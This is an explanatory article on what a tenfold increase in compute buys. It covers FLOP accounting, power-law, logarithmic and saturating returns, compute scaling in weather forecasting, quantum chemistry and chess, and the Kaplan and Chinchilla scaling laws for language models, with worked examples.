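# What Ten Times More Compute Buys: Hard Problems, Scaling Laws and Expected Gains in Language Models

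## Compute, loss and the shape of a scaling curve

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers make one by training it on a very large body of text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review guided by more than 100 experts, developers spent most of the past decade improving models mainly by making this training bigger. People in the field call this scaling and usually discuss it in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Two orders of magnitude are a factor of 100, and half an order of magnitude is a factor of about 3.2.

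### Counting compute

Bengio and colleagues use "compute" mainly for the chips, software and data centres that AI development needs, and note that it can also mean the speed of a processor. In research on scaling, it means the number of arithmetic operations used for a task, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each FLOP is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Because compute in this sense is a total rather than a speed, a developer can reach ten times the compute with ten times as many chips, with faster chips, or by running the same chips for ten times as long. Developers have little room to run chips for longer, because the first stage of training already takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. A three-month run stretched tenfold would last two and a half years.

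Two numbers fix most of the compute in a training run. One is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model that training sets. The other is the number of tokens, the pieces of text (a short word, or part of a longer one) that the model handles as single units. With N parameters and T tokens, the usual estimate of training compute C is

C ≈ 6NT.

Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, which *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for methods of fitting scaling laws, splits between two passes. The forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, takes about 2 FLOP, and the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about 4. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens of text therefore takes about 6 × 10²² FLOP. Ten times that compute could allow 100 billion parameters, 10 trillion tokens, or about 3.2 times more of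 each.

The short formula approximates a longer one, which *ScAn-Bench* gives as C = 6T × (L × (4d² + 2Sd + 3dh) + dV), where L is the number of layers in the model, d their width, h the width of an inner block in each layer, V the number of distinct tokens and S the length of the text that the model processes at once. Every term in the outer brackets is a parameter count except 2Sd, which grows with the length of the text. The short formula omits this term, so it underestimates compute when texts are very long. It also assumes that the model uses all its parameters on every token. For models that use only some of them at a time, N is the number of active parameters, as in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026).

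Developers can spend compute at three points in a model's life.

Pre-training comes first and usually takes the most compute. The model predicts the next token of existing text, and training adjusts its parameters to make the actual next token more probable. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) describes the result as a compressed approximation of the data.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks and training adjusts it according to a score. Compute is counted differently than in pre-training because the model generates its own training data. For one common method, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* adds up the compute for three steps: generating several attempts at each task, running a reference model over those attempts, and updating the model. The first two steps take one forward pass each and the third takes a full training step, for a total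 of roughly 2 + 2 + 6 = 10 FLOP per parameter per token if the reference model is the same size. A tenfold increase in RL compute can go into more tasks, more attempts at each task, or longer attempts.

Inference compute is the compute a trained model uses when it runs, about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. A user can use ten times more of it by letting the model reason ten times longer before answering, or by collecting ten answers and choosing among them. Ord's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025) treats the shift from pre-training compute to inference compute as having consequences of its own. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) compares it to giving employees more time for each task instead of more years of training. A developer also pays for a training run only once, but pays for inference with every answer.

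None of these counts measures money or electricity. The same 6 × 10²² FLOP can cost far more on one generation of chips than on another. Lu (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, proposes calling the compute in a scaling law "logical compute", because it leaves out most details of how a machine carries out the work.

### Loss and benchmarks

During pre-training, developers track a model's progress by its loss, the average error of its next-token predictions. For each token in a text, they compute the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. A probability of 1/2 gives 0.69, 1/10 gives 2.30, and 1 gives 0. The average over many tokens is the cross-entropy loss, and lower is better. A model that gave the right token a probability of about 13.5% every time would have a loss of 2.0.

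No model can bring the loss on ordinary text down to zero, because the preceding text does not always determine the next word. The word after "the capital of France is" is nearly certain, but dozens of words could follow "she opened the box and found a". The loss caused by this unpredictability is the loss floor. The rest is the reducible loss, which a better model could remove. Researchers cannot measure the floor directly, so they estimate it, usually from the same curve they are trying to describe.

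A low loss is rarely the goal in itself, so developers use benchmarks to measure what a model can do. Benchmarks are standardised tests on a fixed set of tasks, often scored as the percentage of tasks the model solves. Loss and benchmark scores do not always improve together. For example, a model might lower its loss by getting better at predicting punctuation and names, without solving any more mathematics problems.

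A scaling law is a formula, fitted to measurements, that relates loss or another measure of performance to model size, data or compute. Lu describes scaling laws as making progress predictable despite diminishing returns. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, Zhao (2026) cautions that a scaling law may summarise behaviour without a complete causal mechanism behind it. Extending the formula past the largest run in the data assumes that whatever produced the pattern will continue to produce it.

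### Three shapes of return

The gain from a tenfold increase in compute depends on the shape of the curve and the developer's current position on it. The table gives an example of each of three shapes, with made-up numbers chosen for easy arithmetic.

| Compute | Power law: reducible loss | Logarithmic: benchmark score | Saturating: benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 30% | 30% |
| 10 | 0.794 | 40% | 60% |
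| 100 | 0.631 | 50% | 75% |
| 1,000 | 0.501 | 60% | 82.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.398 | 70% | 86.3% |

Under a power law, each tenfold increase multiplies the reducible loss by the same factor. If R is the reducible loss and a is a constant, then

R = a × C^(−α),

where α is the scaling exponent. Ten times the compute multiplies R by 10^(−α). The table uses α = 0.1, so each step leaves 79.4% of the reducible loss and removes about a fifth. The percentage stays constant and the absolute gain does not: the first tenfold step removes 0.206 and the fourth removes 0.103.

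Halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/α) times the compute, where α is the scaling exponent, so small changes in α matter a great deal. The multiple is about 10 for α = 0.3, about 1,000 for α = 0.1, and about a million for α = 0.05.

When returns are logarithmic, each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount to the score, 10 percentage points in the table, so the compute required grows exponentially with the score. Going from 30% to 40% takes 9 additional units, going from 40% to 50% takes 90, and the last step in the table takes 9,000. That last step takes a thousand times as much additional compute as going from 30% to 40%, for the same gain.

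When returns saturate, each tenfold increase in compute adds less than the one before, and the score approaches a ceiling. In the table the ceiling is 90% and each increase closes half of the remaining gap, so the first adds 30 points and the fourth adds less than 4. The ceiling may come from the test, because a score cannot pass 100% and some answer keys contain errors. It may also come from the method, whose scores can level off far below 100%.

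The shapes are less distinct than the table makes them look. A power law in the reducible loss is a saturating curve in the total loss. Adding a floor of 1.70 to the column of reducible losses gives total losses of 2.70, 2.49, 2.33, 2.20 and 2.10, which approach 1.70. Benchmark scores often trace an S, slow at the bottom, fast in the middle and slow again at the top. If each tenfold increase in compute triples the odds of solving a task, a model that starts at 10% goes to 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% and 96%. Someone who measured only the middle of that run would report logarithmic returns of 25 points per order of magnitude and would badly overestimate the gain from the last step. Forethought makes the same point about real benchmarks but still considers "logarithmic" a fair summary, because most of the gains fall in the part that looks straight.

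### Reading logarithmic axes

On an ordinary axis, equal distances stand for equal amounts. On a logarithmic axis they stand for equal ratios, so 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 sit at even spacing. Charts of loss against compute normally have two such axes, as do the OpenAI graphs from 2020 in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*. Taking logarithms of both sides of the power law shows why:

log R = log a − α × log C.

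This is the equation of a straight line with slope −α. If reducible loss plotted against compute in this way falls on a straight line, the relationship is a power law, and the slope gives its exponent.

The line looks equally steep everywhere, which makes the diminishing returns easy to miss. On the vertical axis, the drop from 1.000 to 0.794 takes up as much space as the drop from 0.501 to 0.398, although the second is half the size. The horizontal axis compresses differences much more. If the stretch from 1 to 10 units of compute were one centimetre long on an ordinary axis, the stretch from 1,000 to 10,000 would be ten metres long.

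When a chart has only one logarithmic axis, the meaning of a straight line depends on which axis it is. In the familiar chart of transistors per chip against year, the vertical axis is logarithmic, so a straight line means exponential growth, and the chart makes that growth look slower than it is. Charts of benchmark score against compute often have a logarithmic horizontal axis instead, so a straight line means logarithmic returns. Forethought calls these "log-x charts" and warns that they make progress look better than it is.

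On a log-x chart, a new system whose curve lies to the left of the old one's reaches each score with a constant factor less compute, but each further gain still takes the same multiple of compute. A steeper curve gains more from each tenfold increase. A curve that levels off at a higher score reaches results that the old system could not reach with any amount of compute. Telling these cases apart requires measurements of both systems over the same range of compute. Forethought points out that a single high score far to the right may come from an old method with much more compute.

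Lang (2022) observes in *Leon Lang's Shortform*, a series of forum notes, that a scaling line may seem to bend only because nobody has subtracted the loss floor. In the invented figures above, the reducible loss falls by 20.6% at every step, but the total loss falls by 7.6%, then 6.5%, 5.6% and 4.7%, so its curve flattens on two logarithmic axes even though the underlying power law is exact. The commenter Gwern replied that published scaling laws usually include a term for the floor, so this should fool few people. Another commenter thought that researchers might still have estimated the floor wrongly. A bend is therefore weak evidence against a power law until one knows what the author subtracted.

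### Two senses of "infeasible"

When someone calls a tenfold increase in compute infeasible, they may mean that nobody can get it because there aren't enough chips, electricity, money or training data. Or they may mean that a developer could get it but would gain too little. Evidence for one claim has little bearing on the other, because the first depends on factory output and power supply, and the second on scaling curves and the value of better models. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, a forum discussion, argues that a scaling law is false only if loss and compute are related differently than it predicts, so a shortage of compute or data does not refute it. For practical purposes, though, the law has failed once developers can no longer use it to make better models.

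"Too expensive" can mean either that a company lacks compute because it cannot raise the money, or that it has the money but expects a poor return. These are different problems, but the second may lead to the first if investors also expect a poor return and withhold funding.

The phrase "scaling breaks down" is vaguer still. In another entry of his series, from after the release of OpenAI's reasoning model o1 in 2024, Lang lists six claims that people make with it:

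1. The loss leaves its curve. Even after subtracting the floor, larger runs no longer fall on the straight line.
2. The loss stays on its line, but performance on tasks does not improve.
3. Tasks do improve, but so slowly that the money would do more good elsewhere.
4. One of the preceding claims holds, and better or synthetic (machine-generated) data did not help either.
5. Nothing gains reasonably from more scale, whether pre-trained models, reasoning models such as o1, or agents that operate a computer.
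6. Nothing that developers can scale up in the next two or three years will succeed visibly enough to justify the next training clusters, at around $100 billion.

Only a departure from the predicted curve contradicts a scaling law for loss. Benchmark scores can stay flat, and scaling can be a poor investment, even when loss follows the curve exactly. In the table's power law, a tenfold increase in compute removes a fifth of the reducible loss. Two people can agree on that data and still disagree about whether scaling works or has broken down.

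Almost every item on the list is about additional compute yielding too little improvement. The exception is the claim about $100 billion clusters, where disappointing results cut off funding and so prevent the next increase in compute. The list does not include a simple shortage of chips or power.

The commenter Lorec replied that Lang's demand for precision was right and should apply equally to people who claim that "scaling works". They too might mean that the loss falls as predicted, that models solve more tasks, or that the next cluster will earn back its cost.

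## Why tenfold compute moves many hard problems only a little

Diminishing returns to compute are much older than language models. Programmers, meteorologists and chemists have long had to work out how much ten times the compute would help. The answer depends mostly on how fast their method's compute requirements grow with the size of the problem.

### Cost exponents

Suppose a method needs about n^k operations for a problem of size n, where k is the cost exponent. With ten times the compute, the largest affordable problem grows from n to m, where m^k = 10 × n^k. So

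m = 10^(1/k) × n.

If the number of steps grows as the kth power of the problem's size, ten times more compute can handle a problem 10 times larger when k is 1, 3.16 times larger when k is 2, and 2.15 times larger when k is 3. Multiplying the number of steps by a constant doesn't change these ratios, as OpenDSA's textbook *CS2 Software Design & Data Structures* points out. A program that needs twice as many steps at every size handles smaller problems, but it gains the same proportion from a faster machine. The ratios apply when the extra compute is used to solve bigger problems. If the problem stays the same size, it finishes in about a tenth of the time whatever the value of k.

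| Method | How compute grows | What ten times the compute buys | Compute for a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather grid, refined in space and time | Fourth power of resolution | 1.78 times finer | 16 times |
| Accurate quantum chemistry | Seventh power of system size | 1.39 times larger | 128 times |
| Exhaustive search over n bits | 2^n | 3.3 more bits | About a trillion times, from 40 to 80 bits |
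| Random sampling | Inverse square of the error | Error 3.2 times smaller | 4 times, to halve the error |

**Weather.** A physics-based weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and calculates how the air in each box changes over a short time step. Halving the length, width and height of the boxes gives eight times as many boxes. The time step has to halve too, or air could cross more than one box per step and make the calculation unstable. The total work is therefore 16 times greater, so k is 4. Ten times the compute then makes the grid 1.78 times finer, which would take the US global model from boxes 13 km wide to about 7.3 km. Forecasters do not always refine everything at once. Brian Gross of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) told The Next Platform that doubling the resolution takes 8 times the compute. At that rate, ten times the compute would shrink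 the boxes to 6 km.

Many meteorologists want a 1 km grid. Bauer (2016), in *Today's weather forecast*, worked out how much compute this would take at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which then used a grid of about 10 km. A 1 km grid with twice as many vertical levels and ten times as many variables would make the model 2,000 times larger, before counting any extra time steps. ECMWF would need 20 million processors instead of 10,000, which Bauer considered unrealistic. He also warned that a finer grid changes a model's errors and can easily make its forecasts worse, so the extra compute might not improve forecasts even if ECMWF could get it.

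Chemists use a method called CCSD(T) to calculate a molecule's energy from the interactions of its electrons. They call it the gold standard for its accuracy, but the compute it needs grows with the seventh power of system size. According to *Feasibility of accelerating homogeneous catalyst discovery with fault-tolerant quantum computers* (2024), it is hard to apply beyond 15 to 20 atoms. Ten times the compute would raise that limit to between 21 and 28 atoms. *Accelerating CCSD(T) on Graphical Processing Units (GPUs)* (2025) describes a calculation with 1,020 basis functions, which are the mathematical functions used to describe the electrons. It took about two hours on 90,000 processors. With 900,000 processors and no losses in coordinating them, a calculation of the same length could handle about 1,420 basis functions.

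An exhaustive search over n bits tries all 2^n combinations, so each extra bit doubles the work, and a tenfold increase in compute adds only log₂(10) ≈ 3.3 bits, whatever the size of the problem. A machine that could search 1,000 bits could search about 1,003 with ten times the compute. *Orders of Magnitude* reproduces running times from Garey and Johnson's textbook on hard computational problems, for a machine that performs a million operations per second. A method that takes 2^n operations needs 12.7 days for 40 items, 35.7 years for 50 and 36,600 years for 60. A machine ten times faster would still need 3,660 years for 60 items.

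**Sampling.** Pollsters and physicists often estimate an average from random draws. The typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of draws, so ten times as many draws reduce it by a factor of about 3.2. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3.1 percentage points, and a poll of 10,000 about 1.0. Each additional decimal digit of accuracy takes 100 times the compute. The error follows a power law with an exponent of 0.5, far above the exponents for language models.

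### What compute bought in five fields

A grid 1.78 times finer does not make a forecast 1.78 times better. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) collected records of real systems in five fields to find out how much results improve. In most of the fields, they measured compute by the speed of the machine rather than the total number of operations. The two grow together if the time allowed for a move or a forecast stays the same.

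For chess, they followed programs from 1957 to 2019, using matches against people until 2006 and computer championships after that. They measured strength in Elo points, a rating based on game results. For Go, they used games against people since 1990 and inferred each program's rating from its opponent's rank and the handicap. For weather, they compared NOAA's temperature forecasts with the actual temperatures.

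Less data was available for the other two fields, protein folding and oil exploration. Protein folding here means predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chain of amino acids. Researchers test their programs in a regular contest called CASP, which scores each prediction from 0 to 100 by how closely it matches the shape found in the laboratory. Thompson and colleagues went through about 200 papers from the contest and found usable compute figures for only five systems. For oil, they used BP's success rate in exploratory offshore wells. They had planned to include three more companies, but dropped ExxonMobil and Total for lack of data and Chevron because its success rate jumped between 0 and 100% from year to year.

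They then fitted a straight line in each field,

performance = a + b × log₁₀(compute),

where b is the gain from a tenfold increase. The last column of the table comes from a stricter test, which relates the change in performance from one observation to the next to the change in compute.

| Field | Observations | Gain per tenfold compute | Variation explained | Gain in the stricter test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
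| Chess | 31 | 242 Elo | 88% | 93 Elo |
| Go | 104 | 246 Elo | 49% | 209 Elo |
| Three-day temperature forecast | 22 | 0.33°F less error | 94% | 0.21°F |
| Protein folding | 5 | 6.7 points of 100 | 87% | 7.5 points |
| BP's drilling success | 33 | 43 percentage points | 85% | 22 percentage points |

In every field, the fitted returns are logarithmic, which Thompson and colleagues describe as linear improvement from exponential growth in computing power. Chess gives an idea of why. If each player has ten possible moves on each turn, looking four moves ahead takes 10,000 evaluations and looking six ahead takes a million, so ten times the compute lets a player look one move further ahead. The engineers of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov, expected about 200 Elo points per tenfold increase, close to the 242 in the later data.

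The error of NOAA's three-day forecasts fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017. At the average growth rate that Thompson and colleagues estimate, NOAA's computing power rose by about eight orders of magnitude over those 45 years. If returns are logarithmic and each tenfold increase cuts the error by a third of a degree, eight of them cut it by 2.7 degrees, almost exactly the drop that occurred. But the researchers also fitted a power law with an exponent of about 0.036, which would cut the error to 52% of its 1972 value, again 3.0°F. We therefore can't tell from this record whether returns are logarithmic or follow a power law with a tiny exponent. The difference hardly matters for the next tenfold increase, which would cut the error by a third of a degree under the logarithmic formula and about a quarter under the power law.

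The oil figures are harder to interpret because companies drill the easy wells first. At a fixed level of compute, BP's success rate fell by 14 percentage points a year. With a gain of 43 points per tenfold increase in compute, BP had to roughly double its compute every year to keep its success rate level. Its compute actually grew by about 70% a year, which would leave the rate falling by about 4 points a year, or some 80 points over two decades, and that is hard to believe. BP's compute rose so steadily that it is hard to separate its effect from that of the wells getting harder, so the 43-point estimate is less reliable than the others.

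### How much of the gain came from compute

Thompson and colleagues conclude that compute explains 49% (Go) to 94% (three-day weather forecasts) of the variation in performance. This percentage measures how closely the data follow the fitted line, not how much of the improvement compute caused. Satellites, better equations and better search methods improved steadily over the same decades, so a regression on compute alone includes their contributions in the estimated effect of compute.

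To support the claim that more compute causes the gains, the researchers rely mainly on engineers' experience. Before NOAA buys a new machine, it can let a model run for twice as long as a real forecast would allow and check whether the result improves. The researchers also argue that owners would not have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on computers that made no difference. Thompson added in MIT News' *Q&A* that NOAA's performance jumps when it installs a bigger computer. These are good reasons to think that compute causes some of the gain, but they do not show how much. Thompson said in the same interview that users must constantly redesign their algorithms to take advantage of 10 or 100 times more compute, so his estimates combine the effects of the larger machine and the redesign.

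In the stricter test, the gain in chess falls from 242 to 93 Elo points, and compute explains only 3% of the variation. For weather, the effect remains statistically significant in three-day forecasts but not in forecasts for days four to seven. The Go result largely holds. The protein result rests on four differences between five systems, which are too few to support a firm conclusion. Thompson and colleagues reply that the test is demanding because it requires compute to help immediately, while programmers may need years to make full use of a new machine. That is a fair defence, but it means the gain again includes the effect of programming.

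Other evidence suggests that compute contributed less than the highest percentages imply. Thompson and colleagues cite a study which found that a modern chess program running on a single 1994 personal computer would have matched Kasparov, years before Deep Blue did so with far more compute. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* attributes about half of the progress in both Go and a selection of physics simulations to hardware.

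In the cleanest test in Thompson and colleagues' article, the Rosetta@home project, which borrows volunteers' computers to predict protein shapes, used the same software to generate more candidate shapes for each protein. The article's regression gives a gain of only 0.3 points out of 100 per tenfold increase on the hardest proteins, and 0.6 and 0.8 on easier ones. Its text gives gains ten times as large, 3, 6 and 8%, without explaining the difference. With either set of figures, the hardest proteins gained less than the 6.7 points that separated systems in the contest.

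### Small on which scale?

A gain of 242 Elo points means little to someone who does not play chess. The usual formula turns a rating difference D into an expected score, counting a draw as half a win:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

For D = 242, the formula gives an expected score of 80%. If a program gains as much from ten times the compute as the regression suggests, it should score four out of five points against its old version. After two tenfold increases, its expected score against the original version would be 94%.

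Elo is already a logarithmic scale, so the shape of the curve depends on whether results are measured in Elo points or in odds. Adding 242 points multiplies the odds by 10^(242/400), or about 4. The returns to compute are logarithmic in Elo points, but in odds they follow a power law with an exponent of 0.6, higher than the exponent for random sampling. Neither scale is the correct one. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (2021) excludes chess ratings and weather scores from its comparison of algorithms for a related reason: the underlying problems lack either a precise mathematical statement or a provably best answer.

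On Thompson and colleagues' fitted lines, the error in NOAA's four-day forecast in 2017 was about 0.4°F larger than the error in its three-day forecast. Ten times the compute would cut the error by a third of a degree, making a four-day forecast nearly as good as the three-day forecast had been. Bauer says forecasts have historically gained about one day of lead time per decade, and he calls a one-day gain invaluable because it gives people longer to prepare for severe weather.

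Even a gain of 22 percentage points, the lower estimate, could save BP a lot of money. Thompson and colleagues put the average cost of an offshore well at $650 million, so 22 fewer dry wells in every 100 would save about $140 million per well drilled.

### Changing the method

The calculations so far assume that people spend the extra compute on the same kind of method. A better method can help more than several tenfold increases in compute. OpenDSA compares a method that takes n² steps with one that takes n log n. For 1,024 items, the first needs 1,048,576 steps and the second needs 10,240, about a hundred times fewer. On a computer ten times faster, the n log n method can also handle problems almost ten times larger in the same time, compared with 3.16 times larger for the n² method.

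Chemists have found such a change for CCSD(T). Because electrons interact mostly with others nearby, chemists can closely approximate the method using compute that grows only linearly with the size of the system (*Electron Correlation*, 2021). Ten times the compute can then handle a molecule ten times larger, rather than 1.39 times larger, with a small loss of accuracy.

In protein folding, the change of method was AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system whose neural network learned from known protein structures to predict the shape of new ones. A moderate-sized protein might have 10³⁰⁰ possible configurations, and ten times the compute would only reduce an exhaustive search to the equivalent of 10²⁹⁹. Thompson and colleagues include AlphaFold's first two versions in their data and treat them as evidence for the importance of compute. The five systems in that data span a 100,000-fold range of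 compute, over which the fitted line rises by about 33 points. At Rosetta@home's rate on the hardest proteins, the same increase in compute would have added 1.5 points, or 15 on the more generous reading. Over half of the rise therefore seems to depend on the change of method. AlphaFold still needed a lot of compute, so the example does not show that a new idea makes large machines unnecessary.

Weather forecasting has changed in a similar way since 2022. A learned weather model predicts the next state of the atmosphere from the current one, using patterns found in decades of past weather instead of solving physical equations. *GraphCast* (2022), an early model of this kind, produced a ten-day global forecast in under a minute and beat the most accurate conventional system on 90% of 1,380 measures. GenCast, a later model from Google DeepMind, predicts a range of possible outcomes. It beat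 ECMWF's set of physics-based forecasts on 97.2% of 1,320 measures, according to Lee (2026), in *AI 기상예측 모델, 슈퍼컴퓨터 예보를 넘어섰나*. Both comparisons were run by the models' developers.

Public forecasters now use learned models every day. ECMWF began running its model, AIFS, operationally in February 2025, and *Beyond Resolution* (2025) reports that it is about 1,000 times as energy-efficient as conventional systems. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that in ECMWF's tests, it was 12 to 24 hours ahead of the physics model in medium-range forecasts. At Bauer's pace, a lead that size used to take five to ten years. NOAA followed with AIGFS in December 2025. Its conventional global forecasts take about two and a half hours on machines with up to tens of thousands of processors, an official told WVTF's *NOAA and the AI frontier* (2026). AIGFS finishes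 a 16-day forecast in about 40 minutes and uses 0.3% of the computing resources of NOAA's physics model, according to Jacobs in *NOAA's new AI weather system promises faster forecasts with less computing power*.

These savings apply to running the models and exclude both training and the computing used to produce the training data. Daryl Kleist of NOAA told reporters that much of the gain in skill comes from training on past analyses of the atmosphere, which came mainly from the older physics models. ECMWF still combines a physics model with new observations to estimate the state of the atmosphere at the start of a forecast. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (November 2026) described a real-time trial of a system that skips this step by predicting directly from observations.

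Learned weather models do worse than physics models on some forecasts. *AIFS* (2024) reports that an earlier version of ECMWF's learned model had larger errors than the physics model on the first day of a forecast. Lee describes a study from May 2026 in which ECMWF's physics model consistently beat GraphCast and two other learned models on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. A model trained on past weather has few or no examples of such events. For hurricanes, however, Google DeepMind's model gave forecasters about an extra day of accuracy on average, according to The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*. An official at the US National Hurricane Center still warned that individual models can change their predictions wildly from one run to the next. NOAA now also combines 31 learned forecasts with 31 physics-based ones, because the larger set gives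 a better estimate of the uncertainty.

Nobody can plan a change of method the way a company plans a larger computer. *Measuring the Pace of Innovation* counts 25 new families of algorithms in the 1970s, when researchers also improved 30% of the families already known. Both figures fell in later decades, perhaps because researchers had already found the easy improvements or because they had turned from exact algorithms to approximate ones.

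## How a language model's loss falls with training compute

Developers of language models can test the effect of compute by experiment. They train the same kind of model at many sizes, measure the loss each time, and extend the curve to predict the loss of runs they have not yet done. Researchers who study chess programs or weather forecasts have to infer the effect from old records, in which methods and data were improving at the same time. Teams at OpenAI in 2020 and DeepMind in 2022 established the experimental approach for language models. Both found that loss falls smoothly as compute grows, but they gave different advice on how to use the compute.

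### OpenAI's experiment

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models. The training text was about 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, and the datasets from 22 million tokens to the full collection. The team also varied the models' shape, which had little effect on the loss. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

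To isolate the effect of model size, the researchers trained each model on the full collection until its loss had nearly stopped falling. To isolate the effect of data, they trained one model on smaller and smaller subsets. For compute, they followed models of many sizes through training and noted which size had the lowest loss at each amount of compute. On two logarithmic axes, each set of results lay close to a straight line. With N for parameters, D for training tokens and C for compute, the fits were

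loss ∝ N^(−0.076), loss ∝ D^(−0.095), loss ∝ C^(−0.050).

Each formula assumes that nothing else limits the model. The compute exponent is also corrected for batch size, the number of tokens a model processes between adjustments to its weights. The team had used the same batch size in most runs, although the best size changes as the loss falls. Without the correction, the exponent was 0.057.

Since 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%. This percentage applies to the total loss, because the formulas have no loss floor. Kaplan and colleagues knew that the curve had to level off eventually but saw no sign of it in their data.

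Kaplan and colleagues also found that the best model size grows with training compute C as C^0.73. With ten times the compute, a developer should make the model about five times larger and train it on about twice as much text. Larger models learn more from each token, so when compute is the limit, Kaplan and colleagues advised training very large models and stopping well before their loss levelled off. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, points out that this looks odd at first because loss falls faster with data (exponent 0.095) than with parameters (0.076), but each of those exponents applies to models that have no shortage of the other resource.

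The same paper explains why these formulas cannot all hold indefinitely. If a developer follows its advice, data grows only as about C^0.26. When data is the limit, loss falls as D^(−0.095), and therefore no faster than about C^(−0.03). The compute formula predicts a faster fall, as C^(−0.05), so with enough compute it gives losses lower than the available data allows. The two predictions cross at roughly 9 × 10²³ FLOP and a loss of about 1.7. Kaplan and colleagues expected their formulas to fail at or before that point, which they could locate only to within a factor of ten either way.

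### DeepMind's experiment

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, uses three methods to estimate how large a model should be for a given amount of compute. The team trained over 400 models with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens.

First, they trained models of fixed sizes on different numbers of tokens and looked for the best size at each amount of compute. Then they fixed the compute instead and varied the model size within it. A model that is too small cannot learn enough from the text, and one that is too large sees too little text, so the loss traces a valley with the best size at the bottom. Finally, they fitted a single formula to all the runs:

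L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss floor. A/N^α is the loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the loss from limited data. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and data should grow at equal rates. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. It used the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which had four times the parameters and about a quarter of the data. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests and scored more than 7 percentage points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

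The formula explains this result. For Gopher, which DeepMind trained on 300 billion tokens, it attributes 0.052 of the loss to limited size and 0.251 to limited data. For Chinchilla, the figures are 0.083 and 0.163. Compared with Chinchilla, Gopher's extra parameters lowered its loss by less than its shortage of data raised it.

### Why the advice differed

If compute grows a thousandfold, the best model becomes about 155 times larger under Kaplan's rule and about 32 times larger under Chinchilla's. Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the difference came from the learning-rate schedule, which sets how strongly each batch of text adjusts the model and normally tapers off towards the end of training. Kaplan's team had used a schedule of one length and taken losses from partway through, before the tapering could lower them.

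Pearce and Song, and separately Porian and colleagues, later traced much of the gap to how Kaplan's team counted parameters. The team had left out the embedding parameters, a table that turns each token into a list of numbers. This table can make up half or more of a small model's parameters, but only a small part of a large model's.

The effect is visible in the models that Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues trained on about 20 tokens per parameter for *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026). Compute rises about 250-fold from the 186-million-parameter model to the 2.62-billion-parameter one. The total parameter count rises 14-fold, so model size grows as about C^0.48. Without the embeddings, the count rises 25-fold, from 96 million to 2.36 billion, and model size appears to grow as C^0.58. Kaplan's smallest models were far smaller, which would make the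 distortion larger.

Porian and colleagues found two further causes. Kaplan's team raised the learning rate over the first 3,000 steps, which was too long for the smallest models, and it did not tune its training settings separately for each model size. After correcting these and the counting, Porian and colleagues came close to Chinchilla's advice without matching the learning-rate schedule to each run. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, reproduced the gap in two-layer models by counting embeddings or leaving them out.

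The disagreement was mostly about how to divide compute between model size and training data, and a moderately wrong division wastes little compute. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs at most 20% more compute to reach the same loss. The best size is also hard to measure, because for a given amount of compute, loss changes little near it.

### One tenfold step

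Chinchilla's formula depends on model size and data, so finding the effect of compute takes one more step. Training takes about 6ND FLOP, which means that a developer with compute C can only make the model larger by using less text. The loss is lowest at the point where shifting a little compute from one to the other no longer helps. Setting the derivative to zero gives

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β.

As compute grows, the two terms on the best path stay in fixed proportion, so they must shrink at the same rate. Substituting D = C/(6N) and solving gives

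N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β)),

and putting these back into the formula gives

L − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β)).

With the published constants, the scaling exponent for compute is 0.34 × 0.28 / 0.62 ≈ 0.154. It is smaller than both α and β because a developer has to divide each increase in compute between parameters and data.

Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens come to 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. With ten times the compute, increasing parameters and tokens by the same factor gives about 221 billion parameters and 4.4 trillion tokens. The loss from limited size falls from 0.083 to 0.056, and the loss from limited data falls from 0.163 to 0.118. Together these make up the reducible loss, which falls by 29%, from 0.247 to 0.175. (The best split according to the formula gives 30%.) The total loss falls by only 3.7%, from 1.937 to 1.865, because it includes a floor of 1.69 that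 stays the same.

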